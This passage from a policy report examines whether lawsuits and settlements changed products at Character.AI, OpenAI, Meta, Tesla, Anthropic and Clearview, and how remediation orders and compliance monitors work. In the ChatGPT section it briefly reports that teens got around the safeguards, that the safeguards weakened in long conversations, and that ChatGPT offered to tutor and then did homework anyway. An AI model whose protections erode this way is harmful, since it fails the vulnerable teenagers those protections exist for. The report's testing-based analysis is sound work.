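That is fast enough to suggest that the suit, or the publicity around it, was the main trigger. But other pressures followed almost at once. On 11 September the FTC ordered OpenAI and six other companies to answer questions about chatbots and children. On 16 September Adam's father testified to the Senate, and OpenAI announced a separate version of ChatGPT for under-18s the same day. The children's advocacy group Fairplay (2025) responded that labeling something a teen version does not make it safe.

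OpenAI made one potentially important change before the suit. In early August 2025, it replaced GPT-4o, the model Adam had used, with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave fewer bad replies in mental-health emergencies. If that is right, some of the improvement since Adam's death came from a model that OpenAI was going to release anyway.

OpenAI began predicting users' ages in January 2026. When its software estimates that an account may belong to someone under 18, ChatGPT reduces exposure to content such as graphic violence and sexual roleplay, according to OpenAI. The company also had a commercial reason for the change. It had announced, as The Decoder notes, that adults would get access to some previously restricted content, and it couldn't safely offer that without knowing who was an adult.

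Outsiders have tested OpenAI's safeguards much more thoroughly than Character.AI's. Zhu's *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls* used a simulated teen account and found gaps in the age checks and delays in enforcement. In October 2025, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, found that the controls could help if parents set them up, but determined teenagers could easily get around them. It also found that ChatGPT's safeguards weakened in long conversations.

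The most detailed test is Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, named after a package of protections that OpenAI launched in August 2026. Testers ran about 2,000 prompts on teen accounts earlier that summer and repeated the exercise after the launch. Psychiatrists decided in advance which mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a professional.

| Measure | Before the August 2026 launch | After the launch |
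|---|---|---|
| Replies that named a hotline, where the prompt called for a crisis resource | 33 percent | 23 percent |
| Replies that referred the teenager to a specific medical or mental-health professional | 68 percent | 58 percent |
| Homework that ChatGPT completed with Study mode off | About 80 percent | 100 percent |

The crisis figures come from Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, an account of the same test from inside Common Sense Media. Some results were better, with ChatGPT refusing sexual roleplay and more often encouraging teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. The new homework reminder worked as described but didn't change the outcome. In 91 percent of the runs, it offered to tutor the student instead, and ChatGPT then did the assignment anyway.

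Parental alerts performed worst. Testers opened more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked them to parents, and wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. OpenAI later said that alerts start working only about three hours after a parent links an account. That could explain some of the failures, but some of the accounts had been linked for longer. Accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics did produce alerts, two before the launch and two after. The first two arrived three hours and three days late, and the later two arrived within an hour. Alerts may have become faster, but four are too few to be sure.

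The age prediction didn't work in this test either. Testers sent roughly 1,000 prompts over a week from accounts registered to adults, mentioning puberty and middle-school homework, and eventually wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT never switched them to the teen version. The software also uses how long an account has existed and when its owner is active, so it might do better with real teenagers who have used the same account for months. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes the opposite mistake, with adults stuck with the restrictions meant for teenagers.

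OpenAI may have updated the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so the teen package may not have caused the drop in hotline referrals. Common Sense Media also has possible conflicts of interest, since it campaigns for laws on children and AI and has backed a youth-safety measure with OpenAI, the company it was rating. A bigger limitation is that both rounds took place more than a year after Adam died. They can't show whether ChatGPT is safer for a teenager in crisis than it was in April 2025, which is the comparison needed to judge the lawsuit's effect.

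No settlement or court order is known to require any of these safeguards. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that chatbot companies can quietly roll back voluntary protections that get in the way of growth. The safeguards haven't ended OpenAI's legal exposure either. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight states sued the company in October 2026. By December there were 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 2026). OpenAI therefore still has a strong reason to keep its safeguards, at least until those cases end.

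### Facebook's face recognition

Starting in 2010, Facebook scanned the faces in users' photos and suggested whom to tag. An Illinois law requires companies to get written consent before collecting facial data like this, and lets people claim $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. Illinois users sued in 2015. In September 2019, a month after a federal appeals court let them proceed as a class, Facebook stopped turning face recognition on by default. Its settlement with the FTC that July had also required clearer consent, so the lawsuit may not have been the main reason.

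The $650 million Illinois settlement, which a judge approved in February 2021, required Facebook to switch off face recognition for Illinois users who hadn't agreed to it and to delete their face data. It didn't require the worldwide shutdown that the company announced nine months later. Facebook may have gone further because it feared similar claims elsewhere, or because of the scandal that began that autumn when a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal documents.

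Meta deleted the face data but kept the software that had produced it. Texas sued in 2022 over the old feature and won a $1.4 billion settlement in July 2024, when the feature no longer existed. Three months later Meta brought face recognition back for other purposes, comparing faces in suspicious ads with those of celebrities to catch scams and testing video selfies as a way to recover locked accounts. In February 2026 *The New York Times* reported that Meta was planning to let its smart glasses identify people.

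Meta's new uses of facial recognition aren't necessarily repeat violations. Meta says it deletes the face data after each comparison, and users recovering an account can choose whether to record a selfie. Still, the company remains interested in the technology, even though more than $2 billion in payouts ended one use of it.

### Tesla's driver assistance

Tesla's Autopilot can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver has to keep watching the road. In April 2019 a driver in Key Largo, Florida, dropped his phone and reached for it while Autopilot was on. The car ran through an intersection and hit a parked SUV, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

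Tesla had already changed Autopilot by then, under pressure from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator. NHTSA began investigating in 2021 after Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, although it disputed the agency's findings. The recall was a software update, sent remotely, that made warnings more prominent and locked drivers out of automatic steering if they repeatedly failed to pay attention.

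Four months later NHTSA opened another investigation, into whether the recall had worked. It had found 20 crashes involving cars with the update. It was also concerned that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. *Consumer Reports*, which tests cars, found that drivers could still use Autopilot while looking away from the road. Two million cars will have some crashes however good the warnings are, so the 20 crashes don't prove that the update failed. To know whether it helped, NHTSA would need to compare crashes per mile before and after the update.

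The verdict has had no obvious effect of its own. In December 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that the company's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, would let drivers text in some traffic conditions, which does not suggest new concern about distracted drivers. Tesla stopped including Autopilot with new cars in the United States and Canada in January 2026, but it seems to have had stronger reasons than the verdict. A California judge had ruled the month before that Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" was misleading, and the state was threatening to suspend the company's license to sell cars there. Tesla also stood to gain, because buyers who wanted automatic steering would now have to subscribe to Full Self-Driving, and Musk's pay package rewards him partly for the number of subscriptions.

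### Anthropic's settlement with authors

In August 2024 three authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for downloading millions of pirated books. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training a model on books was lawful, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic faced a trial that December and damages of up to $150,000 per book. It agreed in September to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books.

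The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files it had downloaded and its copies of them, but not to withdraw or retrain any model, so users of Claude would have noticed no difference. These terms fit the ruling, because the unlawful act was acquiring and keeping the books, and the authors had not alleged that Claude reproduced them for users.

Anthropic changed how it acquired books before anyone sued. In early 2024 it hired a former head of Google's book-scanning partnerships, then bought and scanned millions of printed books. According to Alsup's ruling, the company had become less keen on pirated books "for legal reasons." This is some of the best evidence in the six cases that the prospect of liability can change a company's conduct.

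The payment may matter more to other developers. A used copy of most books costs far less than $3,000, so a company that expects to pay that much for a pirated copy should buy a used one instead. But the deal is less useful as a guide to other material, such as web pages, which developers can't buy secondhand.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI copied billions of photos from websites and built a search engine that lets police identify a person from a picture. The first lawsuits came in early 2020, and in May the company said it would stop serving private companies and cancel its accounts in Illinois. The American Civil Liberties Union sued later that month under the same Illinois law used to sue Facebook. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview accepted a permanent nationwide ban on giving most private companies and individuals access to its database. It also agreed not to serve any customer in Illinois,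 including the police, for five years.

Clearview paid very little under that settlement, but a court order made its earlier promise enforceable. No such order backs Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors. Clearview probably didn't lose much business because of the order, since its main customers were police forces, and the order allowed it to keep collecting photos of faces.

Regulators in Italy, Greece, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom instead fined Clearview a total of about €100 million between 2022 and 2024, and ordered it to delete their residents' data. Clearview has no offices in the European Union and argues that EU law doesn't apply to it. The Dutch regulator said in 2024 that earlier fines had not changed the company's behavior, and that it was looking into holding the directors personally responsible. Meanwhile, Clearview's database grew from about 3 billion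 photos in 2020 to more than 30 billion.

The fines against Clearview probably failed because regulators couldn't collect them, so they are little evidence of how a fine would affect a company with offices and customers in Europe. Clearview had trouble paying even in the United States, where it settled a separate class action by promising the victims a 23 percent stake in the company instead of cash, so they will receive more if the company that used their faces without permission does well.

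### The order of events

| Case | Harm alleged | First suit or inquiry | Main change | Payout | Was the change binding? | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Suicide and psychological harm among teenagers | October 2024 | Teen model, December 2024; no open-ended chats for under-18s, November 2025 | Private settlements, January 2026 | Not as far as anyone outside knows | Limited; many harmful replies on child accounts before the ban |
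| ChatGPT | Suicide of a teenager | August 2025 | Parental controls, September 2025; age prediction, January 2026 | None reported | No | Extensive; mixed results |
| Facebook face recognition | Collecting face data without consent | April 2015 | Off by default, September 2019; shutdown, November 2021 | $650 million, February 2021; $1.4 billion, July 2024 | Partly; the shutdown was voluntary | None found |
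| Tesla Autopilot | Crashes with inattentive drivers | 2021 | More warnings and lockouts, December 2023 | $243 million verdict, August 2025 | Yes, through a recall | By the regulator and *Consumer Reports*; doubts about the fix |
| Anthropic | Copying pirated books | August 2024 | Buying and scanning books, from 2024 | $1.5 billion, agreed September 2025 | Only the destruction of files | None found |
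| Clearview AI | Collecting face data without consent | January 2020 | No sales to private companies, from May 2020 | About €100 million in European fines, largely uncollected | Yes, from 2022, in the United States | None found |

Only Facebook made its most drastic change after a large payout. Character.AI, Tesla, Anthropic and Clearview had made their main changes before they settled or lost, and OpenAI changed ChatGPT without any reported payout. If payouts influenced these companies, it was mostly through the threat of having to pay. Regulators and lawmakers often put pressure on the companies at about the same time as plaintiffs did, and they could threaten measures that plaintiffs couldn't, such as a recall or a ban on sales.

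The quickest changes were among the easiest. Character.AI added a pop-up within a week and OpenAI added parental controls within about a month, but Character.AI took a year to stop serving teenage chat users. How quickly a company responds is therefore a poor measure of how seriously it has taken a lawsuit.

Outsiders tested ChatGPT and Autopilot most thoroughly and found safeguards in both that often didn't work. The other companies may look better only because fewer people checked whether the safeguards they announced worked.

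These six cases can't show how often liability works. They are famous because the harm was shocking or the payout was huge, and they are mostly American. The list leaves out any developer that quietly fixed a fault because its lawyers were worried, and any that secretly paid a family and changed nothing. It also has no comparison group of similar companies that weren't sued. But six cases are enough to rule out some simple claims. OpenAI released parental controls within weeks of a lawsuit and without a reported payout, so a company doesn't have to pay before it changes its product. Clearview kept adding photos after five countries had fined it, so even a large fine may do nothing if nobody can collect it.

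## Settlements and orders that require a change to the product

Clearview's American settlement included a remediation condition that barred it from selling to most private companies. Courts and regulators impose several kinds of remediation condition, and a company can meet any of them on paper while the harm continues.

### Six kinds of condition

| What the condition fixes | Example | How a company can comply without reducing harm |
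|---|---|---|
| A design feature | Instagram must lock out under-18s after midnight | Teenagers register as adults or switch to another app |
| A measured outcome | An age-estimation model may misjudge only a set share of teenagers | The company tests the model on easy cases |
| An internal process | Meta must respond to most teenagers' reports within six hours | Software sends quick but useless replies |
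| A ban on use | The pharmacy chain Rite Aid may not use face recognition in its stores for five years | The company had already dropped the tool |
| Deletion of data or models | The photo-app company Everalbum must delete models trained on users' faces | The company has already trained a replacement |
| A limit on growth | The bank Wells Fargo may not grow until it repairs its controls | The company gives up its least profitable business and puts off the repairs |

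Suppose a court finds that a chatbot encourages users to harm themselves. The judge could order the company to display a hotline number. Anyone could check compliance by opening the app, but users might ignore the number and keep talking. The judge could instead allow harmful replies in no more than one test conversation in a thousand. The company could then choose the cheapest method that works, and the judge wouldn't need to know how to build a chatbot. But the company would have a reason to train the chatbot on conversations that resemble the test.

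Officials need even less technical knowledge to write a process condition, such as requiring clinicians to review the chatbot every month. But this kind of condition also prevents harm least directly, because the clinicians may find a fault that nobody fixes. According to its assessor, Facebook had a working privacy program during the period when it learned about Cambridge Analytica.

### What Meta agreed to change

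Meta's settlement with the states over teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram combines several of these conditions. The states sued in 2023, alleging that Meta had designed features that drove young people to use the apps compulsively, and had misled the public about the risks. As Fortune (2026) explains, a federal law, Section 230, protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the states sued over Meta's own design and business practices, and the settlement mostly concerns design too.

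The trial began in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. Eight days later Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, without admitting wrongdoing. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, signed the consent judgment the same day, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

Under a settlement announced by the California Attorney General, Meta must limit under-18s to two hours a day and lock them out from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta must also mute teenagers' notifications overnight and during school hours, stop showing them how many likes a post has, remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and offer teenagers a feed that isn't personalized. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists these terms and a requirement that Meta respond within six hours to 90 percent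 of teenagers' reports of harmful content. An automatic reply might meet that requirement even if nobody reads the report, and the other 10 percent could include the most urgent cases.

Meta already had versions of some of these measures. When it introduced special Instagram accounts for teenagers in September 2024, it muted their notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and reminded them to leave the app after an hour. The settlement improves on this because Meta can no longer withdraw the overnight muting at will, and because teenagers can't dismiss a lockout as they could a reminder.

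Two hours is also a generous limit. In a 2023 Gallup survey, US teenagers reported spending an average of 0.9 hours a day on Instagram, so the limit would mostly affect heavy users, who may be the teenagers at greatest risk.

Default settings probably matter more than the number of features. The Knight-Georgetown Institute cites internal Meta data in which fewer than 2 percent of users had adopted some safety tools, and fewer than 1 percent of young US users were enrolled in parental supervision. If adoption is that low, the non-personalized feed will reach hardly anyone, because teenagers have to choose it. The time limits could reach many more teenagers because they are on by default and few parents are likely to look for the setting that removes them, though more parents could do so once teenagers start complaining.

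### The payments and the rivals

Meta will pay $12.1 billion over ten years, and up to $17.1 billion if its rivals accept similar terms. The states can spend the guaranteed money on programs such as after-school activities and youth mental health care. Tech Policy Press reports that about $459 million of the deal concerns older privacy claims from the Cambridge Analytica affair. A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

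The payments are small for a company of Meta's size. The Center for Digital Democracy, an advocacy group, calculates that even the full $17 billion comes to roughly ten days of Meta's profit each year. The guaranteed part comes to about a week. If Meta pays the guaranteed part in equal yearly installments, it is worth about $7.4 billion today at a discount rate of 10 percent.

A larger sum might not have changed Meta's apps any further, because Meta owes the guaranteed $12.1 billion whether Instagram becomes safer or more harmful. Meta and other companies may still learn from the settlement what the next case could cost, and Meta still faces claims from individuals and school districts, which the settlement with the states doesn't resolve. But the direct pressure to make these particular changes comes from the judge's power to enforce them.

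Meta's only variable payments depend on what other companies do. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) explain in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that Meta owes the remaining $5 billion or so if TikTok, YouTube and Snap become bound by equivalent obligations and take on comparable payments. The rivals could do this through their own settlements, new laws or verified voluntary compliance. Meta would then have to cut teenagers' daily limit to one hour and lengthen the lockout to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. The condition could lapse if a new competitor appeared, defined as a similar app that at least 5 million teenagers use for at least 30 minutes a day, four months in a row.

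Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) defends applying the same rules to every company by arguing that teenagers who meet a restriction on one app move to another. That is plausible, and if it happens often, Meta will lose users under a limit on Instagram alone, and teenagers won't sleep more. Meta also has a commercial interest in shared rules, and it agreed to pay billions more and accept tighter limits if its competitors had to follow the same rules. Either it expects to lose many teenagers to competitors without such rules, or it doubts that it will ever have to pay the extra money.

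Paying states to impose rules on a company's rivals could also distort the states' judgment. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose specific rules on its competitors. A month after Meta settled, TikTok made a similar bargain with Alabama, agreeing to pay the state $116.2 million at first and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with it. Alabama can therefore earn more by persuading other states to sign, whether or not TikTok's terms are good for those states' children.

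Two further clauses could make the terms of Meta's deal stricter or weaker. If Meta accepts stricter terms in one state, all the states get them within 30 days. But if a state gives a competitor a more favorable deal over comparable claims, the state has to adjust Meta's terms to match. A lenient settlement between a state and TikTok could therefore weaken the protections on Instagram in that state.

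### How many teenagers an age check may miss

Most of the protections work only if Meta knows who is under 18. Bansal and Hendrix report that the company has a year to start distinguishing between children under 13, teenagers and adults with a required accuracy. The judgment limits the share of 13-to-17-year-olds that a model misclassifies as adults. The limit is different for methods Meta buys and methods it develops itself, and Meta must test the models on data not used to train them.

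Limiting how often the model mistakes teenagers for adults is better than requiring high overall accuracy. If one user in ten is a teenager, a model that classifies everyone as an adult is right 90 percent of the time and misses every teenager. But Meta can reduce this error without improving the model, by being stricter about whom it treats as an adult.

Suppose that a model's estimates form a bell curve around each user's true age, with a standard deviation of 2.5 years. Meta could treat users as adults if the model puts them at 18 or older, or it could require an estimate of at least 21. These invented figures give the following results:

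| User's true age | Treated as an adult if the cutoff is 18 | Treated as an adult if the cutoff is 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 2 percent | Under 0.1 percent |
| 15 | 12 percent | 1 percent |
| 17 | 34 percent | 5 percent |
| Average for ages 13 to 17, in equal numbers | 15 percent | 2 percent |
| 19 | 66 percent | 21 percent |
| 25 | Over 99 percent | 95 percent |

With the higher cutoff, the model misses far fewer teenagers, but it also treats about four in five 19-year-olds as minors until they prove their age. A cap on missed teenagers therefore does not limit how many adults may have to provide identification to use an app they are entitled to use.

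The average also hides large differences by age. At the lower cutoff, the model misses a third of 17-year-olds but almost no 13-year-olds. If Meta tested it only on 13- and 14-year-olds, the error would fall from 15 percent to about 4 percent with no change to the model. A fair test needs a realistic mix of ages and enough people that the result isn't mostly luck.

Testing on new data guards against a different problem, which is that a model can do well on its training examples and badly on people who weren't in the training data. But Meta also needs to know the true ages of the people in the test. Teenagers who have proved their age may be unlike those who lied when they signed up, who are the hardest to find and the most important for the model to identify.

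Even an excellent age model doesn't show whether teenagers are better off. Bansal and Hendrix quote a warning from Arturo Béjar, a former child-safety leader at Meta who testified at the trial, that the settlement addresses serious problems without solving them. Béjar wants "effectiveness obligations," under which an independent party would measure the harm young people experience. Such an obligation would be harder to satisfy on paper than an accuracy target, but also harder to write, because the parties would have to agree on what counts as harm and how much of it Instagram causes.

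### The auditor and the gaps in oversight

An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies. Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices from both political parties must agree on who the auditor is, and this requirement could favor a lenient candidate. The auditor can examine Meta's systems, raw data and internal documents, question its staff, and report concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it. Bansal and Hendrix note that the auditor's other recommendations are non-binding.

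The auditor has much better access than an outside researcher would, and could discover, for example, that the model misses most 17-year-olds. But according to Fortune, the auditor will check compliance for only the first five years of the ten-year term. After that, the states will have to detect violations some other way.

The public may learn little even while the auditor is working. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a platform safety nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Meta's employees may speak more freely as a result. But parents won't be able to use the findings to decide whether to let a child join Instagram, and Meta will avoid the kind of publicity that seems to have changed employers' behavior in Johnson's study of workplace fines.

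The judgment also exempts AI features and chatbots, so it does little about the harms families have alleged against Character.AI and OpenAI. A teenager who has used up two hours on Instagram could presumably spend the rest of the evening talking to a chatbot. CDD makes a similar complaint about advertising, where Meta uses AI to infer what will influence a young person and write a message accordingly. The states filed their suit in 2023, and Meta has changed its products a great deal since. A condition that names particular features can easily miss those the company builds later.

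It is too early to tell how well Meta is complying. As of early December 2026, the judgment is just over three months old, and the age checks aren't due until August 2027. TikTok's deal with Alabama binds one rival in one state, which isn't enough to trigger Meta's stricter time limits. Because the audit reports are confidential, the first useful public evidence will probably come from people who open test accounts, as Common Sense Media did with ChatGPT.

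### Objections from both sides

Some critics think the settlement changes too little of the product. Meetali Jain, the executive director of Tech Justice Law, told Bansal and Hendrix that it relies too heavily on parental controls and leaves in place the default algorithms that keep children on the apps. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, noted that it doesn't address infinite scroll, in which a feed never ends. These objections are largely right about the feed but less convincing about the time limits, which apply automatically unless a parent removes them.

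The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, makes the opposite complaint. *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement is a Bad Deal for Teens* (Greene, 2026) criticizes the settlement's age checks, which affect users of every age, and the control it gives parents over what teenagers do online. Both complaints can be correct. Parents may use the controls too rarely to protect many children, while a few use them to cut off teenagers who depend on the app for support they can't get at home.

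A related objection concerns the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports that some observers believe the terms would have failed a constitutional challenge if a law or court order had imposed them. Meta accepted them voluntarily, and a company can give up rights in a settlement that it might have won in court. But the teenagers and adults who will have to prove their age or lose access at midnight took no part in the negotiations.

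The constitutional question matters more if states try to bind Meta's rivals by law. Courts have blocked several state laws that required age checks or parental consent for social media. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, but general social networks carry much speech that minors have a right to see. A settlement may therefore be the only way for some states to get these terms, which helps explain why they accepted imperfect ones.

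Calvert (2026) writes in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* that neither side gets everything it wants in a settlement. Common Sense Media's tech-policy counsel similarly told Jackson that the deal was imperfect but included many protections the group had long campaigned for. The group's founder, James Steyer, told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta's decision to settle proved that "the prospect of paying real money works." But he also mentioned the damaging evidence at the trial and a bill before California's legislature, so even by his account money was not the only pressure on Meta.

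### What New Mexico won at trial

New Mexico did not join the settlement. In 2023 its investigators had created Facebook and Instagram accounts that appeared to belong to children under 14. The investigators reported receiving explicit material and messages from adults seeking it, according to the payments news site PYMNTS. The state accused Meta of enabling predators to reach minors, which Meta denied.

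In March 2026 a jury imposed a $375 million civil penalty on Meta. After a second trial, without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered the company on 6 August to put another $567 million into a five-year fund to repair the harm. PPC Land reports that he refused the state's request to make Meta redesign its recommendation algorithms.

Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, has criticized the multistate settlement as weaker than his own state's result, according to Fortune. New Mexico did win more money per resident. Its awards total $942 million, or about $440 each, while California will receive between $1.5 billion and $2.1 billion from the settlement, or roughly $38 to $53 each. But an appeals court could reduce or overturn New Mexico's awards, whereas Meta has agreed to pay California.

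The claim is harder to support for the recommendation algorithms. New Mexico won at trial but couldn't get them redesigned, while the states that settled at least got an optional feed without personalization. In a briefing for state legislators, the New Mexico Department of Justice also asks for a law requiring age verification, so that the requirement doesn't depend only on a court order.

### Orders to delete a model

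Some conditions take away what a company gained by breaking the law. If a company trains a model on data it had no right to use, deleting only the data leaves it with most of the benefit, because the model keeps what it learned. The FTC has therefore ordered several companies to delete the models as well.

Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever. In 2021 the FTC alleged that the company had misled some users about whether it would apply face recognition to their photos without their consent, and that it had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts despite promising to delete them. Everalbum had used millions of faces from users' pictures to develop face-recognition technology, some of which it sold to other businesses. The settlement carried no fine, but the company had to delete the photos of former users and any models or algorithms it had developed with the improperly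 obtained photos or face data.

By then the company had closed Ever and renamed itself Paravision. It said that in September 2020, four months before the FTC announced the settlement, it had introduced a new face-recognition model built without any Ever users' data. If so, the company lost little more than an obsolete model under the order. The threat of deletion may have encouraged it to build a replacement without that data in time, which would count as a success, but the company may also have wanted a better model anyway.

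In 2022 the FTC and the Justice Department brought a similar case against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. They alleged that the company had collected children's data without properly notifying parents or getting their consent. Hundreds of children signed up by claiming to be over 13, then changed their profiles to show a younger age and kept using the app. WW paid $1.5 million and had to delete the improperly collected data and destroy any algorithms derived from it.

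Deletion suits harms that come from how a company obtained its data. It is a poor remedy for a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, because the company could train a replacement on lawful data with the same fault. It is also hard to verify, since a regulator has to trust the company to identify every model trained on the forbidden data. For example, an engineer might have used the old model's answers to train a new one. An order covering models developed "in part" from the data might cover the new model too, but someone would have to discover how it was trained.

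The cost of deleting a model also varies widely. A small company can retrain a face-recognition model fairly cheaply, while the developer of a leading language model might lose hundreds of millions of dollars of work and have to withdraw every product that depends on it. A loss that large makes the threat of deletion frightening, but it also makes courts and regulators unlikely to order it. When Anthropic settled with authors over pirated books, it had to destroy the pirated files but kept its models.

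### Rite Aid's ban on face recognition

Between 2012 and 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other wrongdoing. When the system found a match, employees might follow the customer, search them or call the police. The FTC's 2023 complaint described thousands of false matches. Over one five-day period, the system produced more than 900 alerts for a single person at over 130 stores around the country. Employees also stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

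The FTC alleged that Rite Aid hadn't tested its face recognition system's accuracy before using it and hadn't tracked how often it was wrong. False matches were also more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighborhoods. Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using face recognition for security in its stores. It also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms it had developed from them.

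A ban on use is easy for customers to understand and fairly easy to enforce. It also suits a company that has shown it can't operate a system safely, because a regulator doesn't have to decide what error rate would be acceptable. Under the order, once the ban ended, Rite Aid would have to test any similar system for accuracy and bias, and stop using it if the company couldn't control the risks to customers.

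But the ban probably changed nothing in the stores when it took effect. Rite Aid said it had ended the program more than three years earlier, before the FTC began investigating. The company was already in bankruptcy when it settled, and it closed its last stores in October 2025, so nobody will learn whether it would have met the testing requirements. Other retailers could still read the complaint as a list of mistakes to avoid, and this general deterrence may be the case's most useful effect.

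### The cap on Wells Fargo

Most of these conditions give a company little reason to comply sooner than it must, but a limit on growth costs it more the longer it delays. The best-known example is the limit on Wells Fargo, a bank whose employees opened accounts for customers without their permission in order to meet sales targets. The bank paid $185 million in fines in 2016 and later estimated that there might have been up to 3.5 million such accounts.

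In February 2018 the US Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, though the bank could continue to serve customers. To end the restriction, Wells Fargo had to submit acceptable plans for improving board oversight and risk control, carry them out, and have an outside party review the results.

Wells Fargo's managers expected to satisfy the Federal Reserve by the following year, but took until June 2025. In the meantime, JPMorgan Chase, its largest rival, grew from about $2.5 trillion in assets to more than $4 trillion. Wells Fargo turned away some deposits from large customers to stay under the asset cap. It agreed to pay $3 billion in 2020 over the false accounts and $3.7 billion in 2022 over mistreatment of borrowers and depositors, but neither payment lifted the cap.

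The cap on Wells Fargo is good evidence that a regulator can keep up pressure until a company makes repairs, but it doesn't prove that the pressure caused the repairs. The bank also appointed a new chief executive in 2019 and was under orders from other regulators throughout. It took seven years to fix its controls, which is a long time, so either the pressure was weaker than it looked or the problems were much worse than they looked.

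The Federal Reserve's test for lifting the cap was also about the bank's governance and risk controls rather than the number of customers it mistreated. A growth limit gives a company a strong reason to pass whatever test will end it. If the test mainly covers internal processes, the company may greatly improve those processes without treating its customers much better.

The FTC proposed something similar for a technology company in 2023, when it sought to bar Meta from launching new or modified products until an assessor confirmed that its privacy program fully complied with the agency's order. A court could bar a chatbot company from opening new accounts until outside testers found that the chatbot responded safely to talk of suicide. The company would miss out on new customers every month until it passed, so its managers would share the court's interest in fixing the fault.

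A growth limit would leave existing users with the faulty chatbot while they waited for a fix. It also needs an official who can keep checking for years, as the Federal Reserve's bank examiners could. US courts and consumer-protection agencies don't normally have staff inside an AI company, so they would have to appoint someone to do this.

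## Compliance monitors: powers, incentives and results

When a court or prosecutor wants someone to keep checking for years that a company is honoring a settlement or order, the usual choice is an outside compliance monitor. Arlen and Kahan, in *Corporate Governance Regulation Through Non-Prosecution*, counted monitors in 58 of 185 deferred and non-prosecution agreements from 2008 to 2014, leaving out antitrust, tax and environmental cases. Several other kinds of outsider do similar work:

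| Role | Who chooses them | Who pays | What they check | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance monitor | Usually prosecutors, from the company's list | The company | Whether the company keeps its settlement and could prevent a repeat | Prosecutors and the company |
| Auditor | Usually the company | The company | Whether accounts or records meet a standard | The company, and often investors or a regulator |
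| Regulator's inspector | The agency | Taxpayers or the industry | Whether the company obeys rules that apply to everyone | The agency |
| Court-appointed master | A judge | Usually the parties to the case | Whatever the judge delegates | The judge |

These roles overlap in practice. A monitor overseeing a police department under a consent decree reports to a judge, much as a master does, and the "independent auditor" in Meta's settlement with the states will do much of a monitor's work.

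### From selection to certification

In May 2025, the then head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division set out how it selects monitors in *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Galeotti, 2025). The company proposes three to five candidates and names its first choice. Candidates must certify that they haven't worked for the company in the past two years, and the company must promise not to hire the monitor for at least two years after the monitorship ends. Prosecutors interview the candidates, can ask for other names, and recommend one to a committee within the department. Prosecutors and the company aim to finish within 60 business days.

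The company pays the monitor an hourly rate, which the agreement caps. The monitor submits a work plan, which might list the offices to visit and the records to sample, along with a budget for the whole job. The department must approve an updated cost estimate before each phase of the review.

During the review, the company normally has to give the monitor access to its records, sites and employees, though it can withhold confidential legal advice. The monitor reports weaknesses and recommends changes, often after letting the company correct mistakes in a draft. The company typically has a few months to adopt the recommendations or propose alternatives, and takes any dispute to the prosecutors. In follow-up reviews, often yearly, the monitor checks whether the changes work.

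Toward the end of the monitorship, the monitor decides whether to certify that the company's compliance program is well designed and working. Company leaders must also certify this personally, under penalty of law. Prosecutors can then let the agreement end, extend it or go back to court. A monitor can't fine the company or withdraw a product, so the job depends on prosecutors being willing to act on a bad report.

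### What happens when the company pays

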